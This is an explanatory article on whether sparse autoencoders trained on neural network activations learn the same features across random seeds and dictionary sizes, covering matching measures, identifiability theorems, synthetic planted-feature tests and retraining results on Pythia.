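# Do sparse autoencoders learn the same features twice? Random seeds, dictionary size and the search for a stable vocabulary

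## Sparse autoencoders, instruction sets and what a vocabulary must do

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, such as a language model or an image classifier. It learns a long list of directions, called its dictionary, and rewrites the activity as a sum of a few of them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what algorithms a trained network runs, treat the dictionary's entries as words. One entry may stand for Arabic script and another for the digits in a string of encoded data. Researchers then explain the network's behaviour by saying which entries were active and which outputs they made more likely.

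An unstable vocabulary limits how good such an account can be. An SAE starts from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed, and whoever trains it also chooses how many entries the dictionary can hold. Changing either can change the entries the SAE learns. If the change is large, two laboratories can study the same network and produce descriptions that share few terms, with no obvious way to tell whose terms are better.

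### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. Image models do the same with patches of a picture. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studies a model close to the simplest possible case, a language model with a single layer whose main processing block has 512 neurons. Each activation in that block is a vector of 512 numbers, one per neuron, or a point in 512-dimensional space.

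Reading the vector one neuron at a time mostly fails, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues mention a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A neuron in their own small model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so we learn very little from knowing that it is active.

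The leading explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in small networks. A space of n dimensions can hold only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore give a direction to far more properties of its input than it has neurons, so long as few of those properties are present at once. These properties are the network's underlying features. Elhage and colleagues found features hard to define. They settled on defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and they admit that this is slightly circular.

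Their smallest model had to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When all the features were usually present, the model kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the model kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a regular pentagon, but features arranged this way interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31, so a feature of strength 1 also registers at 0.31 on each of its neighbours and at −0.81 on the other two directions. The model's last step is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the negative interference disappears, but the positive interference remains unless an offset cancels it. When features are rare, interference from one seldom coincides with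 another active feature.

A neuron can respond to several unrelated things even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with one neuron, either on or off, that must predict the next token in four equally common situations, each with a different right answer. If the neuron turns on in only one situation, the model can predict that answer with certainty but must guess among three answers the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it turns on in two, the model always guesses between two answers, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. Partly for this reason, they stopped trying to design language models whose neurons each respond to one thing, and looked for the directions after training instead.

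### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes the superposition picture as its starting assumption and tries to run it backwards. If the network builds each activation by adding up a few directions, then a good enough list of directions should allow a second network to take the sum apart again:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + fₘ(x)·dₘ

Here x is the activation, b is a constant offset, and m is the dictionary size, or width. Each dᵢ is a decoder direction, a vector of length one in the same space as x. The number fᵢ(x) is zero or positive and measures how strongly entry i is active on x. For any one input, almost all of these numbers are zero. A dictionary entry is a learned feature, which many papers call a latent. Whether an SAE's learned features are the network's underlying features is in dispute, so the two need separate names.

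Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the machinery in a general form that covers most variants:

Encoder: f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

Decoder: x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Loss: L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f(x))

Row i of the encoder matrix W_enc is a template. The encoder multiplies it with the activation number by number, sums the products, adds an offset, and applies σ, a function that sets most results to zero. The decoder then multiplies each nonzero fᵢ(x) by column i of W_dec, which is the direction dᵢ, and sums the results to get the reconstruction x̂. Each learned feature therefore has an encoder row that detects it and a decoder column that adds it to the reconstruction, and the two can point in different directions. Training adjusts both matrices to lower the loss. The first term of the loss is the squared distance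 between the activation and the reconstruction. The second term, S, penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some designs add another term to revive features that have stopped firing.

In a ReLU SAE, the design that Bricken and colleagues used, σ is the ReLU and S is the sum of all the fᵢ(x), known as the L1 penalty. The decoder directions have to keep length one, because otherwise training could halve every fᵢ and double every dᵢ, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The penalty also makes features come out too weak. If an activation lies exactly along one decoder direction, with strength a, training minimises (a − f)² + λf, and the minimum is at f = a − λ/2 rather than f = a.

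Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed the penalty. Their TopK SAE computes all m encoder outputs, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, and its loss is the reconstruction error alone. Researchers therefore set L0, the average number of learned features active on one input, directly by choosing k, whereas with a ReLU SAE they choose λ and learn the resulting L0 only after training. Gao and colleagues found that, at equal L0, TopK SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than ReLU SAEs, and that the advantage grew with scale.

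In both designs, the SAE encodes each activation in a single pass that takes little compute, rather than searching for the best sparse description. An exact search is NP-hard and so impractical for billions of activations. Bricken and colleagues considered the single pass an advantage because a stronger method might find features that the network itself could never use, since its layers also make one pass with little compute. But it also means that a dictionary reflects the limits of its encoder as well as the contents of the network.

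The loss does not determine the dictionary size either. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on the same 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues went up to 16 million on activations from GPT-4. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but reconstruction is not enough to choose a size. Gao and colleagues point out that with unlimited entries and k = 1, an SAE could place a direction next to every possible activation and reconstruct everything without revealing any structure. The nominal size can also overstate how many entries are in use, because some stop firing. Up to 90% of entries died in tests without countermeasures, compared with 7% in the 16-million-entry dictionary, which used them. Size also affects what the remaining entries mean. A larger dictionary may replace one broad feature with several narrower ones (feature splitting), or contain a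 general feature that does not fire where a more specific one fires in its place (feature absorption).

### A published list and a learned one

An instruction set lists the operations that every processor in a family must carry out, with the binary code and exact effect of each, so it serves as a published contract between chip makers and programmers. Amdahl, Blaauw and Brooks (1964), in *Architecture of the IBM System/360*, defined a computer's architecture as the machine that the programmer sees, apart from the circuits that implement it. IBM's new line had six models with a fifty-fold range in performance, and any valid program that ran on one had to run on every other model with the storage, devices and optional features the program needed. The designers also reserved operation codes for later growth. According to the manual for RISC-V, an open instruction set from the University of California,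 Berkeley, the maintainers aim to keep the small base and each standard extension constant, and to add new instructions only as further optional extensions. The manual's preface lists every ratified module with a version number, and the maintainers raised the base's version from 2.0 to 2.1 when they moved some instructions out of it.

Someone who reverse-engineers a compiled program can start from the instruction set. The bytes decode into known operations, which narrow down how memory is divided. For example, an instruction that loads a 32-bit word shows where a 32-bit value is stored. In June 2022, Olah compared neural networks to compiled programs in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. In this comparison, a network's parameters correspond to the compiled program, its architecture to the processor, its activations to memory, and its feature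 directions to variables.

On this mapping, a learned feature is closer to a variable than to an instruction, and the network's real instruction set, the arithmetic of its layers, is already known. Olah also grants that reverse engineers of ordinary software have to recover variables for themselves, usually without names. But processors operate on bytes, so programs tend to store one thing per byte or group of bytes, and the divisions are often visible. Superposition hides the corresponding divisions in a network, because the feature directions need not line up with neurons and there are more of them than neurons. Interpretability researchers therefore have to learn their list of units from data. Every team that trains an SAE learns its own list, so the field lacks one that means the same thing to everybody, which programmers have had since the 1960s.

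### What a reference vocabulary would need

Leask and colleagues call the ideal set of units canonical, meaning that it is unique, complete and atomic. Only one such set exists, it includes everything the network represents, and none of its units can be divided into simpler ones. A unit for blue squares is not atomic if the network represents blue and square separately.

In practice, uniqueness means that every training run yields the same entries. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) ignores order and scale, so two dictionaries count as the same if each direction in one is a non-zero multiple of some direction in the other. The paper's reasons for wanting this are mostly practical. To label an entry, a researcher gathers the texts on which it is most active and writes down what they have in common, or has a language model do it. A dictionary may have a hundred thousand entries.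 If the next run produces different ones, the labelling has to be redone, and a finding about entry 2,357 applies only to that one SAE. Recurrence matters even more when a company trains an SAE on private data and publishes only the dictionary and its labels. Outsiders cannot inspect the data, so recurrence across runs is one of the few signs they have that an entry reflects the data and not the accidents of a single run. A plausible label is not enough, because *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that features that do not recur can also have plausible explanations.

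The entries in a vocabulary also need stable meanings, a requirement that the definition of canonical units leaves implicit. The entry for Arabic script should be active on the same texts in every dictionary that contains it, and changing its strength should have the same effect on the network's output. Two entries could point in nearly the same direction and still differ in which texts activate them or in how they affect the output.

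An instruction set can meet some of these requirements without meeting them all. RISC-V's maintainers set the list of instructions and the manual defines each one, so the list is the same on every compliant chip. Yet the list is not atomic. Multiplication is an optional extension, and a processor without it can still multiply by running software built from the base instructions. Programmers work with this redundancy without difficulty. A vocabulary could therefore be shared and stable without being canonical, if people agreed to use it. Whether that would satisfy interpretability researchers depends on their purpose. Agreement may be enough for comparing findings, but it is not enough for certifying that something is absent from a network, because the network could contain something the vocabulary leaves out.

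The early hope was that a model has one correct list of features and that an SAE could find it. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) quotes two views that presuppose this. Elhage and colleagues wanted to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", and Olah suggested that such a list might let people check that a model will never lie. Bricken and colleagues were more guarded about whether networks are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, but their evidence leaned towards the first. They trained a second one-layer model from another seed, trained an SAE on it, and looked for the closest counterpart of each learned feature, comparing features by how strongly they fired on the same texts. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the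 neurons of the two models.

That was encouraging but hard to interpret in detail. If a feature had no good counterpart, the two networks could have differed, or the two SAEs could have split similar networks into different features. Paulo and Belrose removed this ambiguity by keeping the network and the data fixed and changing only the SAE's seed. In their largest test, only 30% of the learned features had a counterpart in the other run.

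### Matching two dictionaries

A figure like 30% depends on the procedure for deciding which features count as counterparts. Researchers have to match the entries of two dictionaries before comparing them, because the order of the entries is arbitrary. If someone shuffles the rows of an SAE's encoder and reorders the columns of its decoder to match, the SAE still computes exactly the same function with the same learned features, but comparing the original and shuffled dictionaries position by position would find almost nothing in common.

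The usual yardstick is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The simplest procedure takes each feature of dictionary A, finds its nearest neighbour in dictionary B, and averages the cosines over all m features of A:

mean maximum cosine = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)

*Aligned Training* (2026), for instance, scores stability this way. The weakness of the measure is that several features of A can claim the same neighbour in B, so B may contain features that correspond to nothing and never lower the score. One-to-one matching closes that gap by giving each feature of A a partner of its own. Among all the ways π of pairing the two lists, it picks the one with the highest total:

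one-to-one mean = (1/m) max over π of Σᵢ cos(aᵢ, b_π(i))

With three features there are six possible pairings, but with 32,768 there are too many to try. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best pairing efficiently. Song and colleagues propose a similar measure for the field to share, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), which they adapt from independent component analysis. It has the same formula except that it uses the absolute value of each cosine, so two opposite directions count as a perfect match.

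The same average can result from all the features moving a little or half of them moving a lot, so many papers also give the fraction of features whose match has a cosine above 0.7, an angle of less than about 46 degrees. Paulo and Belrose use a strict version. They match the encoder rows and the decoder directions separately, and call a feature shared only if both matchings assign it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. They call all other features orphans.

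A small example in the plane shows how the measures differ. Suppose dictionary A has three decoder directions, at 0, 50 and 100 degrees, and dictionary B has three at 5, 45 and 170 degrees. The cosines between them are:

| | B at 5° | B at 45° | B at 170° |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 0° | 0.996 | 0.707 | −0.985 |
| A at 50° | 0.707 | 0.996 | −0.500 |
| A at 100° | −0.087 | 0.574 | 0.342 |

A's features have cosines of 0.996, 0.996 and 0.574 with their nearest neighbours in B, so the mean maximum cosine is about 0.86. But A's features at 50 and 100 degrees share the same nearest neighbour, B's feature at 45 degrees. One-to-one matching pairs A's feature at 50 degrees with B's at 45, and A's at 100 with B's at 170, which lowers the mean to about 0.78. PW-MCC is also 0.78, because ignoring the signs of the cosines does not change the best pairing. Two of the three pairs have cosines above 0.7,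 so two features count as shared and one as an orphan, assuming the encoder rows line up in the same way.

Using absolute cosines can make two dictionaries look more alike than they are. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) computes a mean maximum cosine from absolute values and averages it over both comparisons, A to B and B to A. On this measure, B's direction at 170 degrees matches A's direction at 0 degrees with an absolute cosine of 0.985, and the overall score rises to 0.92. Those two directions are nearly opposite, and because an SAE's activations fᵢ(x) cannot be negative, neither feature could replace the other. A measure that keeps the sign therefore seems safer.

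The plane is misleading in one respect, because random directions have larger cosines there than in higher dimensions. Two random directions in a plane have an average absolute cosine of 0.64, so the orphan's 0.34 is worse than chance. In 512 dimensions, Jedryszek and Crook note, the average is about 0.035. Even the nearest of 16,384 random directions would typically have a cosine of a little under 0.2, so 0.7 is very strong evidence that two features are related, though it is still far from the 1 of identical directions. The 0.7 threshold has some support in the data. When Paulo and Belrose matched two SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, a small language model, the cosines fell into a high cluster and a low one. But the threshold is still a convention. Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for the larger Gemma 2 2B when they sorted features across dictionaries of different sizes. *PhysSAE*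 (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve differential equations, reports the fractions above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 instead of relying on a single threshold.

The choice of measure matters more in some cases than in others. Paulo and Belrose found that for the vast majority of their features, the one-to-one partner was also the nearest neighbour, and that switching procedures hardly changed the shared fraction. Jedryszek and Crook found a much larger difference between measures in SAEs trained on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. In one standard set-up, 48% of the learned features had a neighbour with a similarity above 0.7 in another run's decoder, but only 1.7% passed the strict test that also covers the encoder.

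## What theory and synthetic data predict

A dictionary is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the data, up to the order and scale of its entries. When the dictionary is identifiable, a disagreement between two training runs means that at least one of them went wrong, and better training might fix it. But if many dictionaries describe the same activations equally well, we should not expect training to settle on the same one twice, and anyone who wants agreement will have to impose it.

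An activation of GPT-2 small has 768 numbers, and an SAE for it might have 16,384 entries. With so many more entries than dimensions, we can write any activation as a weighted sum of entries in infinitely many ways. Nearly all of those ways use hundreds of entries, so if we allow at most 64, there may be only one left.

### When only one dictionary fits

Song and colleagues make this idea precise by adapting a theorem from Hillar and Sommer's *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011). A code is a list of strengths, one per dictionary entry, and it is k-sparse if at most k of the strengths are nonzero. A dictionary satisfies the spark condition if no two different k-sparse codes produce the same activation.

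The name comes from the dictionary's spark, which is the size of the smallest set of entries that can cancel out to zero with nonzero weights. The condition holds exactly when the spark is greater than 2k. If it isn't, some set of at most 2k entries has a weighted sum of zero. We can then move half of the terms to the other side of the equation to get two different groups of at most k entries that add up to the same activation, so we can't tell from the activation which group produced it.

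In n dimensions the spark is at most n + 1, and random directions almost surely reach that maximum. A random dictionary for GPT-2 small would therefore have a spark of 769, far above the 128 that k = 64 requires. Checking a learned dictionary is much harder because computing the spark is NP-hard, as Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*.

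Now suppose that someone builds activations from a hidden dictionary of m entries that satisfies the condition, using at most k entries at a time. Hillar and Sommer proved that a suitable set of N such activations fixes the dictionary, where

N = k · C(m,k)²

and C(m,k) is the number of ways to choose k entries from m. Any other dictionary of m entries that rebuilds all N activations exactly, with at most k entries each, must contain the same directions, up to order and scale.

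The number of examples comes from a counting argument in the proof. If k is 1, every activation is a multiple of a single entry, and m examples reveal all m directions. For larger k, Hillar and Sommer take every possible group of k entries and make k · C(m,k) examples from each, with varied strengths. A rival dictionary has only C(m,k) groups, so at least k examples from each true group must share a rival group. Those k examples span the true group's whole space, so the rival group must span the same space. Once this holds for every group, intersecting these spaces gives the individual directions. With k = 2, the plane through features 1 and 2 meets the plane through features 1 and 3 in a line, and that line is feature 1.

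For 16 entries and k = 3, there are 560 groups, so N is 3 × 560² = 940,800. The main GPT-2 experiments in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* use 16,384 entries and k = 64, which makes N about 10^363. The SAEs in those experiments were trained on 10^9 activations.

A real SAE does not necessarily need 10^363 examples. Hillar and Sommer show only that this many are sufficient, and they say the number leaves room for improvement. Their version for random data needs only k + 1 examples from each group, or 2,240 in the small case. In the large case it still needs about 10^182, because any theorem that requires examples from every group of 64 entries needs at least 10^180. Language presumably uses a tiny fraction of those groups, so a useful theorem for SAEs has to work with the combinations that occur.

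### Where trained SAEs fall short of the theorem

Song and colleagues argue that TopK training pushes an SAE towards the conditions of the theorem. The SAE must have exactly k-sparse codes, zero reconstruction error and data that covers enough combinations. Its encoder must also pass what they call the round trip, meaning that decoding any k-sparse code and encoding the result gives back the same code. They prove that an SAE that passes also satisfies the spark condition. If two k-sparse codes decoded to the same activation, the encoder could return only one of them, so the other would fail the round trip. Two TopK SAEs that meet all these conditions on the same data must have the same dictionary, and this conclusion doesn't require knowing the true features.

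TopK SAEs have exact sparsity by construction, unlike ReLU SAEs, but neither design meets the remaining conditions on real activations. The proof compares exact sums, and under the spark condition two codes count as different even if their activations differ by one part in a billion. The TopK SAEs for GPT-2 with k = 64 left about 11% of the variance unexplained, so they cannot make distinctions that fine. The coverage condition fails because no training set could contain the 10^180 groups it requires.

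The encoder must also recover the entries that make up an activation, which can be hard. Suppose a dictionary has three entries of unit length. Entries a and b lie along two of three perpendicular directions, and c points equally towards all three. Only one combination of these entries gives the activation a + b. But an encoder that scores each entry by its overlap with the activation gives a and b a score of 1 and c a score of 1.15. If it keeps the two highest-scoring entries (k = 2), it picks c and drops a or b. An SAE could solve this small example by learning encoder rows that differ from its decoder directions. But once a dictionary has more entries than the activation has dimensions, no encoder matrix can cancel every overlap.

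### A theorem for approximate reconstruction

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, start from conditions that a trained SAE could plausibly meet. They drop the requirement of zero error and replace the spark condition with a graded one:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

Here z is a code, Dz is the activation it adds up to, and δ is a small number. Entries that nearly cancel would make Dz much shorter than z, and entries that overlap heavily would make it much longer. The classical form of this condition, the restricted isometry property, covers every possible group of entries. Nelson and colleagues require it only for the entries active on either of two inputs drawn from the data. The condition then no longer involves an astronomical number of groups, and anyone can estimate δ for a trained SAE.

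Suppose two SAEs meet this condition, both reconstruct almost every activation to within a small error, and the combinations and strengths of active entries vary enough. Then their dictionaries nearly agree, as do their codes, and the disagreement shrinks to zero as the error does. After the paper was accepted, its three authors translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. They found that their original assumption about varied strengths was too weak and repaired the theorem by replacing it with a stronger one.

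The assumption about varied combinations may be the hardest to satisfy. It requires that, for any given entry, two inputs can share that entry and no other. An SAE with one entry for dogs and another for labradors violates this assumption if the dog entry is active on every labrador, because two inputs about labradors then always share both entries. Nelson and colleagues also make clear that their theorem does not guarantee that two runs that nearly agree have found the features that generated the data.

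They also prove that two SAEs with identical dictionaries can produce different codes. Their construction puts several entries in one plane. If the entries are at 0, 27, 63 and 90 degrees, an SAE can reconstruct an activation at 45 degrees from the outer pair, each at strength 1, or from the inner pair, each at about 0.75. Both codes use two entries and leave no error, so their TopK loss is the same. This is a serious problem for a vocabulary, because entries in identical dictionaries need not have the same meanings.

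### Local minima and the shape of the best dictionary

Even when one dictionary is best, training may not find it. If the loss were convex (bowl-shaped), every run would reach the same lowest value, and the starting weights would matter much less. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) analyses an approximation to the loss that holds when features are rare, and shows that it is not convex overall. It divides into pieces, one for each pattern of which true features activate which entries. Within a piece, the loss is convex in the decoder when the encoder is fixed, and convex in the encoder when the decoder is fixed. Different starting weights can place two runs in different pieces.

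The smallest example has two perpendicular features and two dictionary entries, only one of which can be active at a time. Suppose the first entry responds to both features and the second to neither. The first entry then does best by reconstructing each feature as the point halfway between them, for a total loss of 1. Small changes to the encoder alone or the decoder alone do not help, and the second entry receives no training signal because it never fires. A dictionary with zero loss exists, but ordinary gradient steps from this configuration do not lead to it.

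Tang and colleagues also show that an SAE can reach zero loss without learning the true features when its dictionary has more entries than there are features. For example, it can rebuild a feature that points east by summing one entry that points north-east and one that points south-east. If the limit on active entries allows both to be active at once, the error is zero even though no entry points east.

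Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studies which dictionary is best under the L1 penalty, assuming a perfect encoder. The results give little reason to expect that a large enough dictionary will make the learned features stable. If an activation uses two perpendicular entries at strengths 3 and 4, the penalty is 7. A single entry pointing in the activation's direction reconstructs it equally well at strength 5, for a penalty of 5. With unlimited width, the best dictionary therefore has one entry for each data point, or one for each set of data points that lie in the same direction from the offset b. Dorrell proves that the problem becomes convex only when the dictionary has about N²/2 entries for N data points, which is 5 × 10^17 entries for a billion activations.

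Dorrell derives conditions that every optimal dictionary of practical width must meet. Features that activate independently of each other meet them easily. A feature that is active only when another is active cannot meet them unless the two point in the same direction, so an optimal dictionary never contains "dog" and "labrador" as separate overlapping entries. Instead, it turns them into mutually exclusive categories, which is one explanation of feature splitting and absorption. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of learned features in an SAE for GPT-2 small and found no violations on the kind of text the SAE was trained on, but some pairs violated the conditions on French and German text and on computer code.

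The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so many different dictionaries could meet them. They also distinguish agreement between SAEs from accuracy about the network. If a network represents "dog" and "labrador" as overlapping features, two perfectly trained SAEs might both learn "labrador" and "any other dog" instead. Both would misdescribe the network, and their agreement would reflect the loss function they share.

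### Experiments with planted features

Researchers can test some of this by inventing a dictionary, generating activations from it and training SAEs on the result. They can then compare each learned dictionary with the planted one, using the same one-to-one matching and absolute cosines that they use to compare two runs. Song and colleagues did this for three relations between the number of entries and the number of planted features. The scores are for TopK SAEs with the correct k:

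| | Planted features | Entries | Active at once | Match with planted features | Match between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 16 | 16 | 3 | 0.97 | about 0.97 |
| Too many entries | 80 | 160 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Too few entries | 800 | 80 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

In the matched case the activations had eight dimensions and the training set had 50,000 examples, far fewer than 940,800. But Hillar and Sommer's bound for random data suggests that 50,000 examples fix the dictionary with a probability of at least 95%, although they state the bound for a different distribution of strengths. So the data very probably determined the dictionary, and the TopK SAE found it. A standard ReLU SAE scored only 0.63 on the same data. That is little better than chance, since by a rough calculation 16 random directions in eight dimensions would score about 0.6 if we paired them with the planted ones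 as favourably as possible.

SAEs with twice as many entries as features still recovered the planted features well, but they agreed much less with each other. Song and colleagues call the cause selection ambiguity. Once every feature has an entry, the spare entries also settle near planted features, and the data don't determine which features get the extra copies. For example, with two perpendicular features, P and Q, and three entries, one run might learn P, P and Q, and another P, Q and Q. Each dictionary contains both features exactly, so each scores 1 against the truth. But matching the two runs pairs a spare P with a spare Q, which lowers the score to 0.67. Part of the gap therefore arises because the comparison with the truth uses only the best 80 of the 160 entries, while the comparison between runs uses all of them.

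With too few dictionary entries, the SAEs had to leave out most features, and both scores fell. Song and colleagues report nearly the same figures, 0.74 and 0.62, for a version with 20-dimensional activations. In 20 dimensions, 80 random directions would score about two-thirds if each could be paired with its closest match among 800 planted features. A score of 0.74 is only slightly better, and it does not mean that the SAEs recovered three-quarters of the features.

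In real language, a few words and topics are very common and most are rare. Their frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common item appears a tenth as often as the first. To imitate this, Song and colleagues divided 800 features into ten clusters with Zipf frequencies and trained SAEs with 80 entries. The number of entries that matched features in a cluster grew roughly as the cluster's frequency to the power 1.34, so a cluster ten times as common got about 22 times as many entries. By that formula, the most common cluster gets about 36 of the 80 entries and the rarest gets one or two.

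The same SAE can therefore have too many entries for some features and too few for others. In a larger dictionary, common features may have spare entries while rare ones have none. Song and colleagues also simulated 400,000 features with a long tail of rare ones. In dictionaries of 80 or 160 entries, they found only a weak link between how often a feature was active and how well two runs agreed on it, but at 10,000 entries the link was strong.

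Two results from planted data suggest that agreement between runs is not a reliable measure of how well SAEs recover the true features. When Song and colleagues divided 800 equally common features into more and more clusters that appear together, agreement between runs rose from 0.62 to 0.67, but the match with the planted features stayed at about 0.74. Wang and colleagues found a larger mismatch when they planted 100 features in 80 dimensions, with five active at a time and Zipf frequencies, and trained ordinary TopK SAEs with 100 entries. The runs matched each other at 0.57 but the planted features at only 0.48, so agreement was not the practical lower bound on recovery that Song and colleagues had described. The data don't fully explain the low recovery, since an SAE that learned its features in a fixed order matched the planted features at 0.81 on the same data.

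### How far the matched case extends

A TopK SAE of the right size may not reliably find the right features, despite the score of 0.97. Nelson and colleagues ran a similar test at a more realistic scale, with 4,096 planted features in 768 dimensions and SAEs of 4,096 entries. Their TopK SAEs agreed between runs at only 0.61. The planted features could have negative strengths, and an ordinary TopK SAE needs two opposite entries to represent such a feature. Nelson and colleagues then changed one part of the design at a time, and agreement rose to 0.94 when they let entries take negative strengths. The encoder in Song and colleagues' proof also keeps the sign of each strength, so it is closer to this design than to the usual one.

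The dictionary was now nearly stable, but the codes still differed between runs. On a given input, only 49% of the entries active in either run were active in both. To find out whether the dictionary or the encoder was responsible, Nelson and colleagues kept the learned dictionaries and replaced the encoder with a slower search that picks entries one at a time. The overlap rose to 91%. They then trained SAEs whose encoder refines its code over five steps, with a penalty on entries that overlap too much. Agreement between runs reached 0.999 for the dictionaries and 99.7% for the codes. On this data, the one-pass encoder was the main remaining obstacle to stability, as expected from the round-trip condition.

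The results also depend on how the planted features are used. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the planted dictionary has 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at once, and the SAEs have the correct size and sparsity. Three newer SAE designs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. The TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one of the two versions of the data. Explained variance, which researchers can always compute on real activations, was a poor guide to whether an SAE had recovered the planted features.

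### Features that share a plane

The spark condition can fail even when a dictionary has exactly the right size. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so three features in one plane are enough to bring the spark down to 3. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* tests this case with 32-dimensional activations built from 100 planted features. Eighty of the features point in generic directions and 20 lie in a single plane. Each activation is the sum of eight features, all at strength 1. With k = 8, the theorem requires a spark above 16, so it does not apply to this dictionary.

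TopK SAEs recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly from every seed. The features in the plane had a counterpart with a cosine of at least 0.7 in another run only about a quarter of the time. They are harder to recover consistently because about half of the activations contain two or more of them. Their sum is a single point in the plane, and many other pairs of directions would add up to the same point.

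The individual directions changed across seeds, but the spaces that the unstable entries spanned were clearly more alike than chance would predict. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* interprets this as each run finding the same region but choosing different axes to divide it. That is probably part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it, even here. Two directions in a plane count as a match if they are within about 46 degrees of each other, so a random direction has a one-in-four chance of matching any other and would almost certainly match at least one of 20. If each run had placed 20 entries in the plane, nearly all of them would have reappeared. Many of the unstable entries must therefore point partly out of the plane, mixing its features with others.

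The planted directions can still be estimated from the data. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* takes activations on which exactly one unstable entry was active, adds that entry's direction back to the part of the activation the SAE failed to reconstruct, and clusters the results. The cluster centres lie much closer to the planted features than the learned entries do. However, the method requires knowing how many features share the plane, and retraining the encoder with the improved directions fixed did not improve reconstruction. There is therefore no evident reason why training an SAE to minimise reconstruction error would favour the true directions.

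### Data without an answer key

All of these scores require a list of the true features, and real activations come without one. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) points out that we can compute how well an SAE recovers the true features only on synthetic models. Synthetic data can show that a mechanism is enough to make runs disagree, but not that the same mechanism is at work in a language model, as *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* concedes about its plane. Synthetic data also cannot test the assumption that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, because the experimenter builds that assumption into the data.

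Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) consider the usual synthetic tests too small and unrealistic to be meaningful. The standard model in their *SynthSAEBench* plants 16,384 features, some of which occur together or depend on broader ones, and it reproduces several problems seen in language models, including good reconstruction with poor features. Nelson and colleagues had found that their simpler data required a more powerful encoder, but *SynthSAEBench* complicates the case for one. SAEs with a stronger encoder, which chooses entries one at a time and subtracts what each explains before choosing the next, used the interference between features to reconstruct activations better without learning the planted features.

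Their own tests on real activations again gave different results. On Pythia 160M, the encoder that had made synthetic dictionaries almost identical had a lower reconstruction error than an ordinary TopK SAE, but slightly less agreement between runs (0.80 against 0.81). The ordinary TopK SAE's agreement between runs was also far higher on Pythia than on the independent planted features, where it was only 0.61. Neither success nor failure on planted data therefore reliably predicts how a design will perform on real activations, and researchers have to retrain real dictionaries to measure how much they change with the seed.

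## Retraining with a different seed

The basic retraining experiment on real activations changes only the SAE's starting weights. The network, the layer and the training text stay the same, so any difference between two dictionaries must come from SAE training.

### Two runs, then nine

Paulo and Belrose ran their main experiment on Pythia 160M, whose training text, the Pile, is public. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 entries on the output of the sixth MLP, the part of a layer that contains its neurons. They used the same 8 billion tokens, in the same order, for every SAE. Each decoder started as a copy of its encoder, but the two could diverge during training, so their strict test covers both.

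Two runs shared 42% of their features by this test. Many of the rest were far from matching, with an average cosine similarity of 0.33 where the encoder and decoder matchings picked different partners. The lower figure of 30% comes from an SAE with 131,000 entries trained on one MLP of Llama 3 8B. That SAE also had a larger dictionary and different training text, so we can't attribute the drop to model size alone. The figures are the same in Paulo and Belrose's first draft of January 2025 and the version published at ICLR 2026.

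They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, for a total of nine SAEs and 36 pairs to match. With two SAEs, 58% of the features in either one had no counterpart in the other. With nine, about 35% of the features in a given SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in each new run, only about 1% would have had no counterpart (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). Features must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to recur.

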